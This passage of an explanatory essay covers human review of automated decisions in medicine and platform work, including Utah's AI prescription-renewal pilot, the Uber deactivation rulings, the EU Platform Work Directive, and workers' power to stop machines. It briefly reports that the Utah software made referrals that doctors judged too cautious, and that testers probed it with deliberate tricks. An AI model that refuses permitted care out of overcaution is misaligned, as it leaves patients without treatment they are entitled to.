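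The software referred the patient to a doctor in the remaining 28 percent of cases. Doctors considered 31 percent of these referrals too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. But the state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

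About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when people deliberately tried to trick the system. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, adds that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, and that an independent evaluation had begun. These results are encouraging for supervised use, but they can't establish that the software is safe without a doctor's approval, because a doctor was approving every prescription.

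It is also unclear how many phase-two decisions doctors would review. The agreement requires them to review every one, but Fierce Healthcare describes a 10 percent sample, which would leave about 900 of the 1,000 patients' renewals unreviewed.

Utah has expanded the programme. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reported three new pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Another company, Nolla Health, may diagnose and treat mild acne. Because it starts new treatments, two doctors must independently approve each prescription at first, and they must agree with the AI at least 95 percent of the time before the company can apply for lighter review. A severe incident returns the whole service to full review by doctors. This fallback is sensible if the company keeps enough doctors available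 for the reviews.

Federal regulators have not intervened so far. The FDA could try to regulate Doctronic as a device, because software that deals directly with patients doesn't qualify for the decision-support exemption. But the agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### When a second look helps

If doctors review AI only occasionally, they may also lose the skill that makes their review useful. The best-known evidence comes from Polish clinics that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that the same 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after.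 The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after.

A drop of six percentage points in three months is alarming, but the study was observational, and loss of skill is only one possible explanation. In the later period, the doctors also found adenomas in only about 25 percent of patients when they used AI. Unless the AI made them worse, that suggests something else had changed, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. The study is a good reason to keep measuring how clinicians perform without AI, but it is weak evidence for how much skill they lose.

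The Swedish MASAI trial shows that changing the human's role can work well. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two forms of breast screening. In the standard form, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI first scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas in the higher-risk images. One radiologist then read the mammograms with low or moderate scores, and two read the rest.

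Hernström and colleagues (2025) report that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, with almost the same rate of false positives. Radiologists performed 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group. Finding more cancers does not always help, because some would never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues (2026) therefore counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, which screening may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, so reducing the number of readings had not led to more of them.

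MASAI took place in one Swedish region with one AI product, one make of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, so other clinics might not get the same results. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial didn't test removing people. It succeeded by using AI to decide where a second human reading was most useful. Utah's plan to review routine samples in phase three will target human review less well unless reviewers deliberately check riskier drugs and patients more often.

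### The insurer's doctor

Insurers also employ doctors to sign decisions that can deny patients care. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a medical file. Software had flagged mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the test or procedure, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna said the system was simple sorting software that sped up payment for routine care.

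Under SB 1120, a California law in force since January 2025, AI and other software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide that care is unnecessary. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

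Those requirements make the rule much stronger than one that only requires a signature. A doctor who approved a batch of denials without reading them would break this rule, but would satisfy one that only required a human in the loop. Regulators can inspect the software, but as with Lavender, they would also need records of how people reviewed its output. The rule doesn't cover employers that fund their own health plans, because federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules.

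California and Utah guard against opposite errors. An insurer's software does most harm when it wrongly refuses care, so California requires a human to make the refusals. In Utah, Doctronic's software is more dangerous when it wrongly approves a drug, and its refusals already go to a doctor.

### Who is liable for following or rejecting advice

American malpractice law mostly judges a doctor who uses AI by the ordinary standard of care. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) works through the possible cases. Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 10 mg and the software recommends 30 mg for a particular patient. A doctor who gives 30 mg and injures her could be liable, because he departed from standard care. If he gives 10 mg and she would have done better on 30 mg, he is probably not liable. The law therefore encourages doctors to use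 AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which protects patients from strange advice but also discourages doctors from following good advice that is unusual. This could change if following AI becomes standard practice.

Jurors may be harder on doctors who reject a correct warning. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) asked members of the public to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the case didn't mention AI, 56 percent sided with the patient. That rose to 73 percent if AI had flagged the bleed, and fell to 50 percent if AI had missed it too. These were short hypothetical cases, not trials with expert witnesses. But a radiologist who heard about the results might well order extra tests after every AI alarm, true or false.

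A patient can also sue the hospital or the software's developer. US courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product, which makes claims against developers uncertain. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software.

All this supports the argument that a signature can make the clinician a "moral crumple zone", the person who takes the blame when a software error injures a patient, even though she had little control over the software. The hospital buys the software to save time and sets a pace that leaves her little time to check its output. She can't inspect how it works, and experiments suggest that she will miss many of its errors.

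There are good replies to this argument. A doctor usually has far more control than a Patriot missile crew, since she can question the patient, order a test or refuse to sign. Doctors have long taken responsibility for work they didn't do themselves, such as a resident's. Malpractice insurance normally pays the damages, and employers share the liability. A 2025 Utah law also shields doctors' income and personal assets from patients' lawsuits, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *As states lose OB-GYNs, some — including Utah — look to limit medical malpractice* (2026). Clinicians would also have less reason to check what they sign if they faced no consequences for signing it.

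These replies are convincing when the doctor has the time and authority to disagree, but much less so when she has 40 files to sign before lunch and her employer counts each rejection against her. In that case, it would be fairer and more effective to hold the employer liable for the pace it set.

Utah's pilot is unusual in separating the signature from the responsibility. Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, and the AI office tells the public that the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched". But under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only role in a renewal is to be its named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. This protects the doctor from becoming a scapegoat before the licensing authorities, but it also means that the name on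 the prescription gives the patient less assurance than she might assume.

Patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, found the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries, TechTarget reports. The state has since had the terms changed to clarify liability. The difficult cases would come in phase three, because a doctor who never saw a renewal is unlikely to have been careless in reviewing it. An injured patient would probably have to show negligence in the doctors' protocol or by the company.

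## Dismissal by software: human review for platform workers

The employee who reviews a driver's dismissal works for the company that is dismissing him, whereas a clinician who signs a prescription owes a duty of care to the patient. Platforms such as Uber, which match workers with customers through an app, use software that can flag a driver for suspected fraud. The driver may then lose his account, which the platforms call deactivation. European law limits their power to do this without a human decision, and in 2023 a Dutch court examined what the human must contribute.

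### Two reviewers in Kraków

Four drivers took Uber to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal after the company accused them of fraud and permanently closed their accounts. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, Uber described a two-step procedure. Software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of an operational risk team then made the decision, and internal protocols required them to look for other facts that would confirm or rule out the fraud.

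The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that another law authorises. All three exceptions require safeguards, and under the first two, people must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), a commentary on the Dutch judgments, Metikoš explains that under European guidelines the human's role can't be merely symbolic, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

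In 2021 a lower court had accepted Uber's account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the court found "meaningful human intervention" because a specialised team investigated each case and two employees had to agree. But the drivers had not contested Uber's description of the procedure, and Dutch civil courts treat an uncontested statement as proven, as EU Law Analysis (2021) points out. We can therefore learn little from the ruling about what the team actually did.

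The appeal court wanted more evidence, and Uber didn't have enough for three of the four drivers. Uber could not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, and nothing showed that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them respond. According to WageIndicator's summary of the judgment, *April 2023*, Uber failed to show that its Kraków risk team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible enough for the court.

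An interview is sensible to look for because it can bring in information the software never had. Suppose the software flags a driver for taking a detour to raise the fare. Two reviewers who see only the GPS trace will both confirm that the route was too long, but their agreement adds almost no information. Patriot crews who saw the same false track reinforced each other's mistake in a similar way. The driver can tell the reviewers that the police had closed a bridge, and they can check. But a company could also hold an interview after it has already decided.

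### Explanations and the loophole

The court decided two other cases on the same day, 4 April 2023. One concerned how Uber matches drivers with passengers and sets fares, and the other concerned Ola, a rival that gave its drivers a "fraud probability score". The drivers wanted to know how these systems worked. Both companies replied that this was a trade secret, and Uber added that fraudsters could use the information to evade detection.

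The court largely sided with the drivers. Metikoš reports that the companies had to disclose the factors behind their automated decisions and roughly how much weight each one carried, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. They could keep only some details secret. Uber was slow to comply. In October 2023, a court ordered it to pay €584,000 for withholding information from two drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by ADCU, the drivers' union that supported the cases.

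The court also read the right to this information as applying only to *fully* automated decisions, so the driver whom Uber had interviewed lost the claim for an explanation as well. This gives companies an unfortunate incentive to add a person to the process. If they can show that the person did something, they may escape both the restriction in Article 22 and the duty to explain the software, even when the software largely determined the decision. Metikoš preferred the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which had ordered a company to explain a decision that was only partly automated.

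The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023, in a case about credit scores. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, a fraud score might count as the decision if reviewers nearly always follow it. But a driver would have to prove how often they do, and the company holds the records needed to prove it.

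### No reviewer at all

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, of €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber's software automatically suspended accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. If the ratings stayed low, the software closed the account permanently. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL cites the "complete absence of human intervention".

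Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The company told reporters that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*). The Dutch authority agrees that the violations have stopped.

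If the fine is upheld, it will establish that even a temporary suspension can be serious enough to need a human decision. That is reasonable for people who live on what they earn each week. The case would offer little guidance on reviewers who approve whatever the software suggests, because the authority found no reviewers to assess.

In a pending Dutch collective action, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the claimant alleges that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides, according to Rechtspraak's court register. Nobody could review each of those decisions, because a platform makes them constantly and within seconds. If the claim succeeds, people would probably have to control pay by setting the rules and checking their effects, as they do with weapons that fire too quickly for a person to approve each shot.

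### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The European Union's *Directive (UE) 2024/2831 du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, is much more specific about reviewers than the GDPR is. Its rules on algorithmic management also protect self-employed people who work through a platform. Most importantly, they cover decisions that software takes *or supports*, so a company can't avoid them by having a person give final approval.

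| Stage | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| By the first working day | Explain its automated systems in writing, including the main factors they use and the grounds for closing accounts |
| Before changes that affect working conditions | Update that information |
| At least every two years | Evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with their representatives involved |
| When it restricts, suspends or closes an account | Have a human being make the decision, and give written reasons by the day it takes effect |
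| When a worker asks for a review | Give a precise written reply within two weeks |
| When a decision has violated the worker's rights | Correct it within two weeks, or offer compensation if it can't be corrected |

Platforms may not process any data about a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, and they may not use personal data to predict whether someone will join a union.

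The platform must have enough staff to oversee its systems, with the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override automated decisions. It may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing this job. Few other rules on human control protect the overseer. Without this protection, the platform could cut the bonus of a reviewer who reinstates many drivers, or decline to renew her contract, and her formal power to override the software would have little practical effect.

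Any driver who asks can also speak to a contact person about the facts and reasons behind a decision. This conversation would be like the interview in the Amsterdam case, though it may come after the account has closed. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that violated workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions and may have to change the software or stop using it.

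The directive doesn't, however, specify how long a review should take or how many cases one reviewer may handle. The person who made a decision, or a colleague, may answer the complaint about it. Cigna's doctors had competence and authority but still signed denials in batches, so regulators will again need records of how people review cases.

The directive also does not require a platform to keep an account open during a review. A driver who earns €600 a week and gets her account back after two weeks has lost €1,200. It's debatable whether the platform must also offer her compensation once it has corrected the decision by reopening the account. A separate article gives workers a right to redress for violations, including compensation, but she might have to go to court for it. If she has no savings, a much better safe state than a promise of a review would be for the platform to pay her average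 earnings during the suspension.

### Four countries out of 27

Unlike the GDPR, a directive generally takes effect through national laws, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. Haász reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026) that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status. In 2024, no government voted against the directive and only Germany abstained, according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026).

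Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft law by the day before the deadline. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps. Unions also warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour law while implementing the new rules, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*.

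A driver in Paris or Berlin generally can't sue a private company for breaking a directive that the national parliament hasn't yet turned into law. National courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and a worker who suffers a loss may have a claim against the state. In the meantime, Article 22 of the GDPR applies everywhere, but it still has its loophole. The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice. The court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for being late with a law on whistleblowers, but such cases usually take years.

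### Control over the worker

Human control of the software does little to protect a driver if the person in control, like the software, serves the company. The driver needs the right to learn the reasons for a decision, respond to them and have someone change the result. Being able to contest the decision gives him a role that the target of a missile never has. He doesn't have to show that the software malfunctioned, because a correct calculation can still apply an unfair rule.

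Human review of a single case can miss some kinds of unfairness. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's ranking system unlawfully penalised couriers who missed a booked shift, because it treated illness and strikes like any other absence. A manager reviewing one courier's ranking would have found that she did miss the shift and that the software had scored her correctly under the rule. The rule itself was the problem, and only a union, a regulator or a statistician with data on many couriers could show its effects.

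This is why the directive gives workers' representatives a part in the periodic evaluations. Platforms must also give them detailed information about automated systems and consult them before introducing or substantially changing such systems. An expert can help the representatives, and the platform pays for this if it has more than 250 workers in the country and the cost is proportionate. Platforms must also provide a private channel through which workers can contact each other and their representatives, which matters for couriers who may never meet their colleagues.

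Some countries go further. In Germany, an employer generally needs the agreement of its works council, an elected body of employees, before it introduces technology that can monitor staff. This is closer to real control than a right to be consulted, because the council can block a system until the two sides agree or an arbitration panel decides. But only employees can elect a works council, so this right, like many others, depends on whether a driver is an employee.

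### When control proves employment

Courts have long treated a company's control over how someone works as evidence that the person is an employee. Platforms usually describe drivers and couriers as independent contractors, who typically have no right to the minimum wage, sick pay or protection from unfair dismissal. But a platform can exercise more control than many human supervisors do, by using an app to set prices, rank workers and punish them for refusing jobs.

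Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that couriers for Glovo were employees. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that Uber drivers were "workers", a British category with some employee rights, partly because Uber set the fares and used ratings and penalties to manage them. Later that year an Amsterdam court ruled that Uber drivers were employees, and Eurofound's *Amsterdam court rules in favour of employee status Uber* compares that court's treatment of algorithmic control with the British ruling and Spanish law. Uber appealed. The Dutch Supreme Court has since clarified that no factor in deciding employment status outranks the others. One factor is whether the driver acts as an entrepreneur outside the platform, so two drivers under the same algorithm might have different legal status.

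The directive makes this easier for workers to prove. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes employment unless the platform proves otherwise. The Commission estimates that about one in five platform workers has the wrong status.

To satisfy the GDPR, a platform such as Uber needs to show that its staff investigate drivers, question them and decide whether they may continue working. But in a dispute over employment status, the same evidence suggests that the platform supervises and disciplines drivers like an employer. Removing the staff wouldn't solve the problem, because control through software also counts in these disputes.

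Platforms can also avoid their obligations by subcontracting. Some German food delivery platforms use couriers employed by another firm. These couriers can elect a works council, but their employer may have no say over the app that manages them. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports the German upper house's proposal to make platforms employ couriers directly. The directive requires equal protection for people who work through intermediaries, but it lets governments decide how to provide it.

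### Beyond platforms and beyond Europe

The directive doesn't cover a warehouse employee whose shifts and warnings come from software, unless the work is organised through a platform. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workers. The Commission's web page *Future of Work in Europe* mentions guidance on the subject, which would not bind employers. The EU's AI Act classes software that helps decide on dismissals as high-risk.

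American workers depend mostly on state and city law. In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. He shared the concern about unregulated software but thought the bill's restrictions too broad and its notice requirements unfocused. Since January 2025, Seattle has required human review when an app company deactivates a worker.

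In 2026 the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, adopted its first convention on platform work. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch want governments to ratify it as a global minimum. The convention will bind only the countries that ratify it.

### How often is the software wrong?

Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared of wrongdoing. So roughly one in seven respondents reported losing access to work over accusations they were later cleared of.

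This figure is worrying, but it isn't an error rate. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and the survey relies on what they remembered and chose to report. On the other hand, some innocent workers probably gave up or failed to convince anyone. The figure also doesn't show how many workers got their accounts back because a person reviewed the case. Measuring the effect of human review would require platforms to publish how many accounts they deactivate, how many workers appeal, and how many they reinstate and how quickly. An independent panel should also recheck a random sample of deactivations, because many workers never appeal.

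Even with good software, a large share of accusations could well be false. Suppose a platform has 100,000 drivers and 1 percent of them cheat each year. Its software catches 90 percent of the cheaters and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest drivers. It will flag 900 cheaters and 990 honest drivers, so more than half of its accusations will be wrong. A reviewer who knows only that the software is "99 percent accurate" with honest drivers will trust its accusations far too much.

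### Cost, delay and fraud

Employers object that reviewing every case is expensive. The platform in the example above would have 1,890 cases a year. If each took an hour, including a call to the driver, one full-time employee could handle nearly all of them. Real investigations may take longer, and a small company would find them harder to afford. But the objection is weaker for large platforms. If Uber deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, as it said in its own defence, it had about one such case every three days.

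Delay is a more serious concern. If a passenger reports at two in the morning that a driver assaulted her, nobody would want him to accept another ride before the office opens. The directive requires a person to make even that decision. A platform that operates all night can keep someone on duty to suspend accounts within minutes. An urgent suspension needs less evidence than a permanent one, and a fuller review can follow. The same urgency is much harder to justify for a low rating or a suspicious detour. Quick suspensions can also create danger. Drivers in about a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

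Uber's argument about fraud also has some merit. If a company published the exact threshold at which a detour looks suspicious, dishonest drivers would stay just below it. A driver can defend himself without knowing the threshold, but he needs to know which trips the company is asking about and what it thinks he did. Organised groups could still compare what drivers are told and work out some of the rules, so a platform may have good reason to withhold particular details. The Amsterdam court did not rule this out. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrets must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

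Human reviewers also make mistakes, as they did in Michigan's unemployment system, and have prejudices. A platform could reasonably argue that well-tested software would treat drivers more consistently than hundreds of hurried employees. That is a reason to use software to find suspicious cases and to check whether reviewers treat similar drivers alike. But the platform still needs to hear from the driver, who may be the only person who knows, for example, that a bridge was closed.

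## The worker's own power to stop: emergency stops and refusal of unsafe work

Someone who works beside an industrial robot can usually press a button to stop it without asking a manager, whereas a driver has no button to stop fraud-detection software from closing his account. The robot worker has this power because the machine could crush her, even though she doesn't own it and may not understand its software. Many workers also have a legal right to leave dangerous work, and Toyota lets assembly workers halt production over a missing bolt. Whether people use these powers depends heavily on what they expect to happen to them afterwards.

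### Three ways to stop a machine

An emergency stop is typically a red button on a yellow background. Under the international standard ISO 13850, it must override the machine's other commands, and resetting it must not restart the machine. Someone has to give a separate start command, ideally after checking that nobody is in the way. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide, explains that workers must have a button wherever they might need one, but only as a backup. Guards and sensors must provide most of the protection, since a machine can trap a worker's arm before she can react.

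IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately.
- Category 1 uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled stop, but leaves the power on.

The equipment maker Schneider Electric explains that designers choose a stop category based on the risks of the particular machine. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a machine whose motors still have power could move again.

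Suppose a robot is swinging a 40-kilogram engine part when a worker sees a colleague step into its path. In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power and the brakes clamp on. But if the stop also cuts power to the electromagnet gripping the part, the part falls. From a height of 1.5 metres, it would land about half a second later at nearly 20 kilometres an hour.

A category 1 stop slows the arm smoothly before cutting the power. The arm may move further towards the colleague as it slows, and the stop relies on the motor controls, which may be what has failed. If the magnet is on the same supply, it will also drop its load when the power goes off. A category 2 stop keeps hold of the part, but it suits a brief pause better than an emergency. The best solution is a gripper that needs power only to open, such as one held closed by springs. Engineers have to plan this safe state in advance, as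 they do with an insulin pump's fallback mode.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, added a "normal stop". According to IBF Solutions, this function should stop the robot safely, for instance without dropping its load, and is meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Workers who have no other convenient way to stop a robot may press the emergency button every time they need to clear a jam.

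The revision requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in 2011, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, also lists new clauses on cybersecurity and on a "single point of control", which means that a robot takes commands from only one place at a time, so nobody can start it from an office while a technician is inside its cage. The standard doesn't apply to military or medical robots, although ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that the standard's principles can be useful for them.

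### Leaving dangerous work

A stop button does not protect workers from a weak floor or toxic fumes, so they also need to be able to refuse a task. The main international rule on refusal is in Convention 155 of the International Labour Organization (ILO). American law has a narrower rule, and the right to pull Toyota's cord comes from company policy.

| Power | Who may use it | Necessary belief | Who may restart work | Protection from reprisal |
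|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Anyone within reach | None in the design standard | An operator, with a separate command | Mostly company policy and general safety law |
| ILO Convention 155 | Any employed person | Reasonable justification to believe there is an imminent and serious danger to life or health | The employer, after dealing with the danger | No "undue consequences", as national law and practice define them |
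| US safety rule | An employee | Reasonable fear of death or serious injury, with no time for an inspection and no reasonable alternative | The employer | No discrimination for refusing, but no right to pay |
| Toyota's cord | Any worker on the line | Something is wrong, even a minor defect | A team leader | Company policy |

The International Labour Organization's *Occupational Safety and Health Convention* (1981) protects a worker who leaves a dangerous work situation. She has to report the danger to her supervisor immediately, and the employer can't make her return while it remains imminent and serious. The convention's weakness is that it protects her only from "undue" consequences, which lets each country decide how much an employer may do to her. It also covers only employed people, so the self-employed drivers who told Human Rights Watch that they accepted unsafe rides to protect their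 ratings would fall outside it.

In 2022 the ILO also made a safe and healthy workplace one of its fundamental rights. Malaysia's Department of Occupational Safety and Health (2026) tells workers this in a handbook that also quotes the rule on leaving danger. ILO members are expected to respect the fundamental rights even if, like the United States, they haven't ratified the convention.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the American rule in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). In June 1974, a maintenance worker at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio fell to his death through a wire screen that hung about 20 feet above the floor. Two of his colleagues, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, complained to managers about the screen, and Deemer contacted federal safety officials. The next day, a foreman ordered the two men to do their usual maintenance on an old section of the screen. When they refused, the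 company sent them away without pay for the remaining six hours of their shift and put written reprimands in their files.

The court unanimously upheld the rule that protected them, but stressed that it would rarely apply. Employees normally have to ask for an inspection, and the government can then ask a judge to order the employer to remove the danger. Employees may refuse to work only if they act in good faith, a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury, and there is too little time for the normal procedure. They must also have asked the employer to fix the problem, where possible.

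The normal procedure worked poorly in this case. Officials proposed a $600 penalty for the screen, and nearly five years after the death, a review commission gave Whirlpool another six months to correct it. The refusal didn't fix the screen either. The rule gives employees no power to order repairs, so the foreman could have sent somebody else up onto the screen. Deemer and Cornwell also waited more than five years for the Supreme Court to decide whether the law protected them.

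Some industries have broader rules. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* describes seven laws that let an employee refuse a task she reasonably believes would violate that law, without having to show that her life was in danger.

### Toyota's cord

A Toyota assembly worker can pull a cord or, in some plants, press a button if she notices a defect or can't finish her task in time. A signal shows where the problem is, and her team leader comes to help. The line usually keeps moving until the car reaches the end of her work area. If they haven't fixed the problem by then, the line stops until the leader restarts it.

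Because of this short delay, a mistaken report causes little disruption, so a worker can raise a problem when she only suspects one. But if someone's arm is caught in a press, the machine has to stop immediately, so factories need emergency stops as well.

The cord works only if managers want people to pull it. At General Motors' factory in Fremont, California, former workers recalled that stopping the line was close to forbidden. GM closed the plant in 1982. Two years later, it reopened as a joint venture with Toyota and rehired many of the same people, who now had cords and used them. The quality of the cars improved greatly, so the workers had evidently not been the main obstacle to quality. The cord was not the only cause of the improvement, because Toyota had also changed the training and the organisation of the work.

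### Why people keep working

Suppose a worker thinks there is a one in 20 chance that a strange noise means a machine is about to injure someone. It is worth stopping the machine for ten minutes to check. But if her manager reprimands people for false alarms, stopping it gives her a 95 percent chance of a reprimand. Protecting only workers who turn out to be right would give her a strong reason to keep quiet, so the protection has to cover reasonable mistakes.

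Workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had the authority to stop unsafe work. But when consultants interviewed the crew a few weeks before the April 2010 explosion that killed 11 workers, only about half felt they could report risky actions without reprisal, according to *The New York Times*. This was one rig, and reporting a risk differs from halting a job, but someone who is afraid to report a risk probably won't stop work because of it.

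Pressure to work fast can have a similar effect without any explicit threat. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), call-centre nurses at the American health company Kaiser Permanente said that monitoring software and AI put speed and savings ahead of safety. In KVIA's reprint, *Nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026), seven current and former nurses said managers routinely criticised people who spent more than 15 minutes on a call. Seven people can't represent a whole workforce, and unhappy nurses are more likely to talk to reporters. But a nurse who doubts the software's advice needs time to ask more questions, and a target for call length discourages her from taking that time.

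### Nurses who disagree with the software

Suppose hospital software warns that a patient may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and recommends a large amount of intravenous fluid. The nurse knows that the patient's kidneys have failed and that the fluid could build up in his lungs. She wants to override the recommendation and call a doctor.

Her position differs from Deemer and Cornwell's because the patient bears most of the risk. If the software is right and she is wrong, he may die for lack of treatment. A hospital therefore has a better reason to review her decision than Whirlpool had to punish the two men for refusing to step onto the screen.

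National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, surveyed 2,300 members in 2024, and 29 percent of respondents said they couldn't override AI with their own clinical judgment, Healthcare Brew reports. Nearly half said automated reports often didn't match their assessments. The union was campaigning on the issue, so these figures may be too high for nurses in general. Senator Ed Markey has described nurses who need permission from a supervisor "three floors away" to override AI, according to MeriTalk.

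#### The California bill

California came close to giving health workers a right to override AI systems. The California Nurses Association, a union, argued in *Safeguards for A.I. in Health Care* (2026) that employers expect clinicians to follow systems they can't independently evaluate. The union co-sponsored AB 2575, a bill to protect workers who overrode such a system because they judged this appropriate for the patient or necessary to obey the law. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists and social workers, the bill would also have protected workers who followed a system their employer had provided or approved. Anyone who suffered retaliation could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner.

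According to a California State Assembly analysis, another provision would have barred AI developers and hospitals facing a lawsuit from arguing that a worker's failure to override the software released them from liability. This would have made it harder to use nurses as a moral crumple zone, blaming them for the software's failures.

Hospitals opposed the bill. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* objects that it would have prohibited adverse action against a worker who overrode the software "even when a patient is harmed". Committee members at the licensing board also worried that the wording might shield employees from professional accountability, according to another California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) paper.

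This objection has some force, because a hospital should be able to discipline a nurse who dismisses a correct sepsis warning without looking at the patient. Capitol Weekly described the bill as banning retaliation based "solely" on an override, which might have left room to discipline the nurse for failing to examine the patient. But a hospital that wanted to punish a sensible override could also have looked for another reason to discipline the nurse.

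Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. He objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide clinical questions beyond the office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). His message did not discuss the liability provision. But he signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when they use decision-support software. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had campaigned for, and that the new laws limit the use of AI to fire people.

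A narrower bill could answer both objections. It could protect any override that a competent colleague might reasonably have made, even if it turned out badly. This standard resembles the reasonable-person test in the Whirlpool case. A panel of clinicians could judge whether the override met it, and the Labor Commissioner would only have to decide whether the hospital had punished the nurse for her decision.

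#### Other bills and contracts

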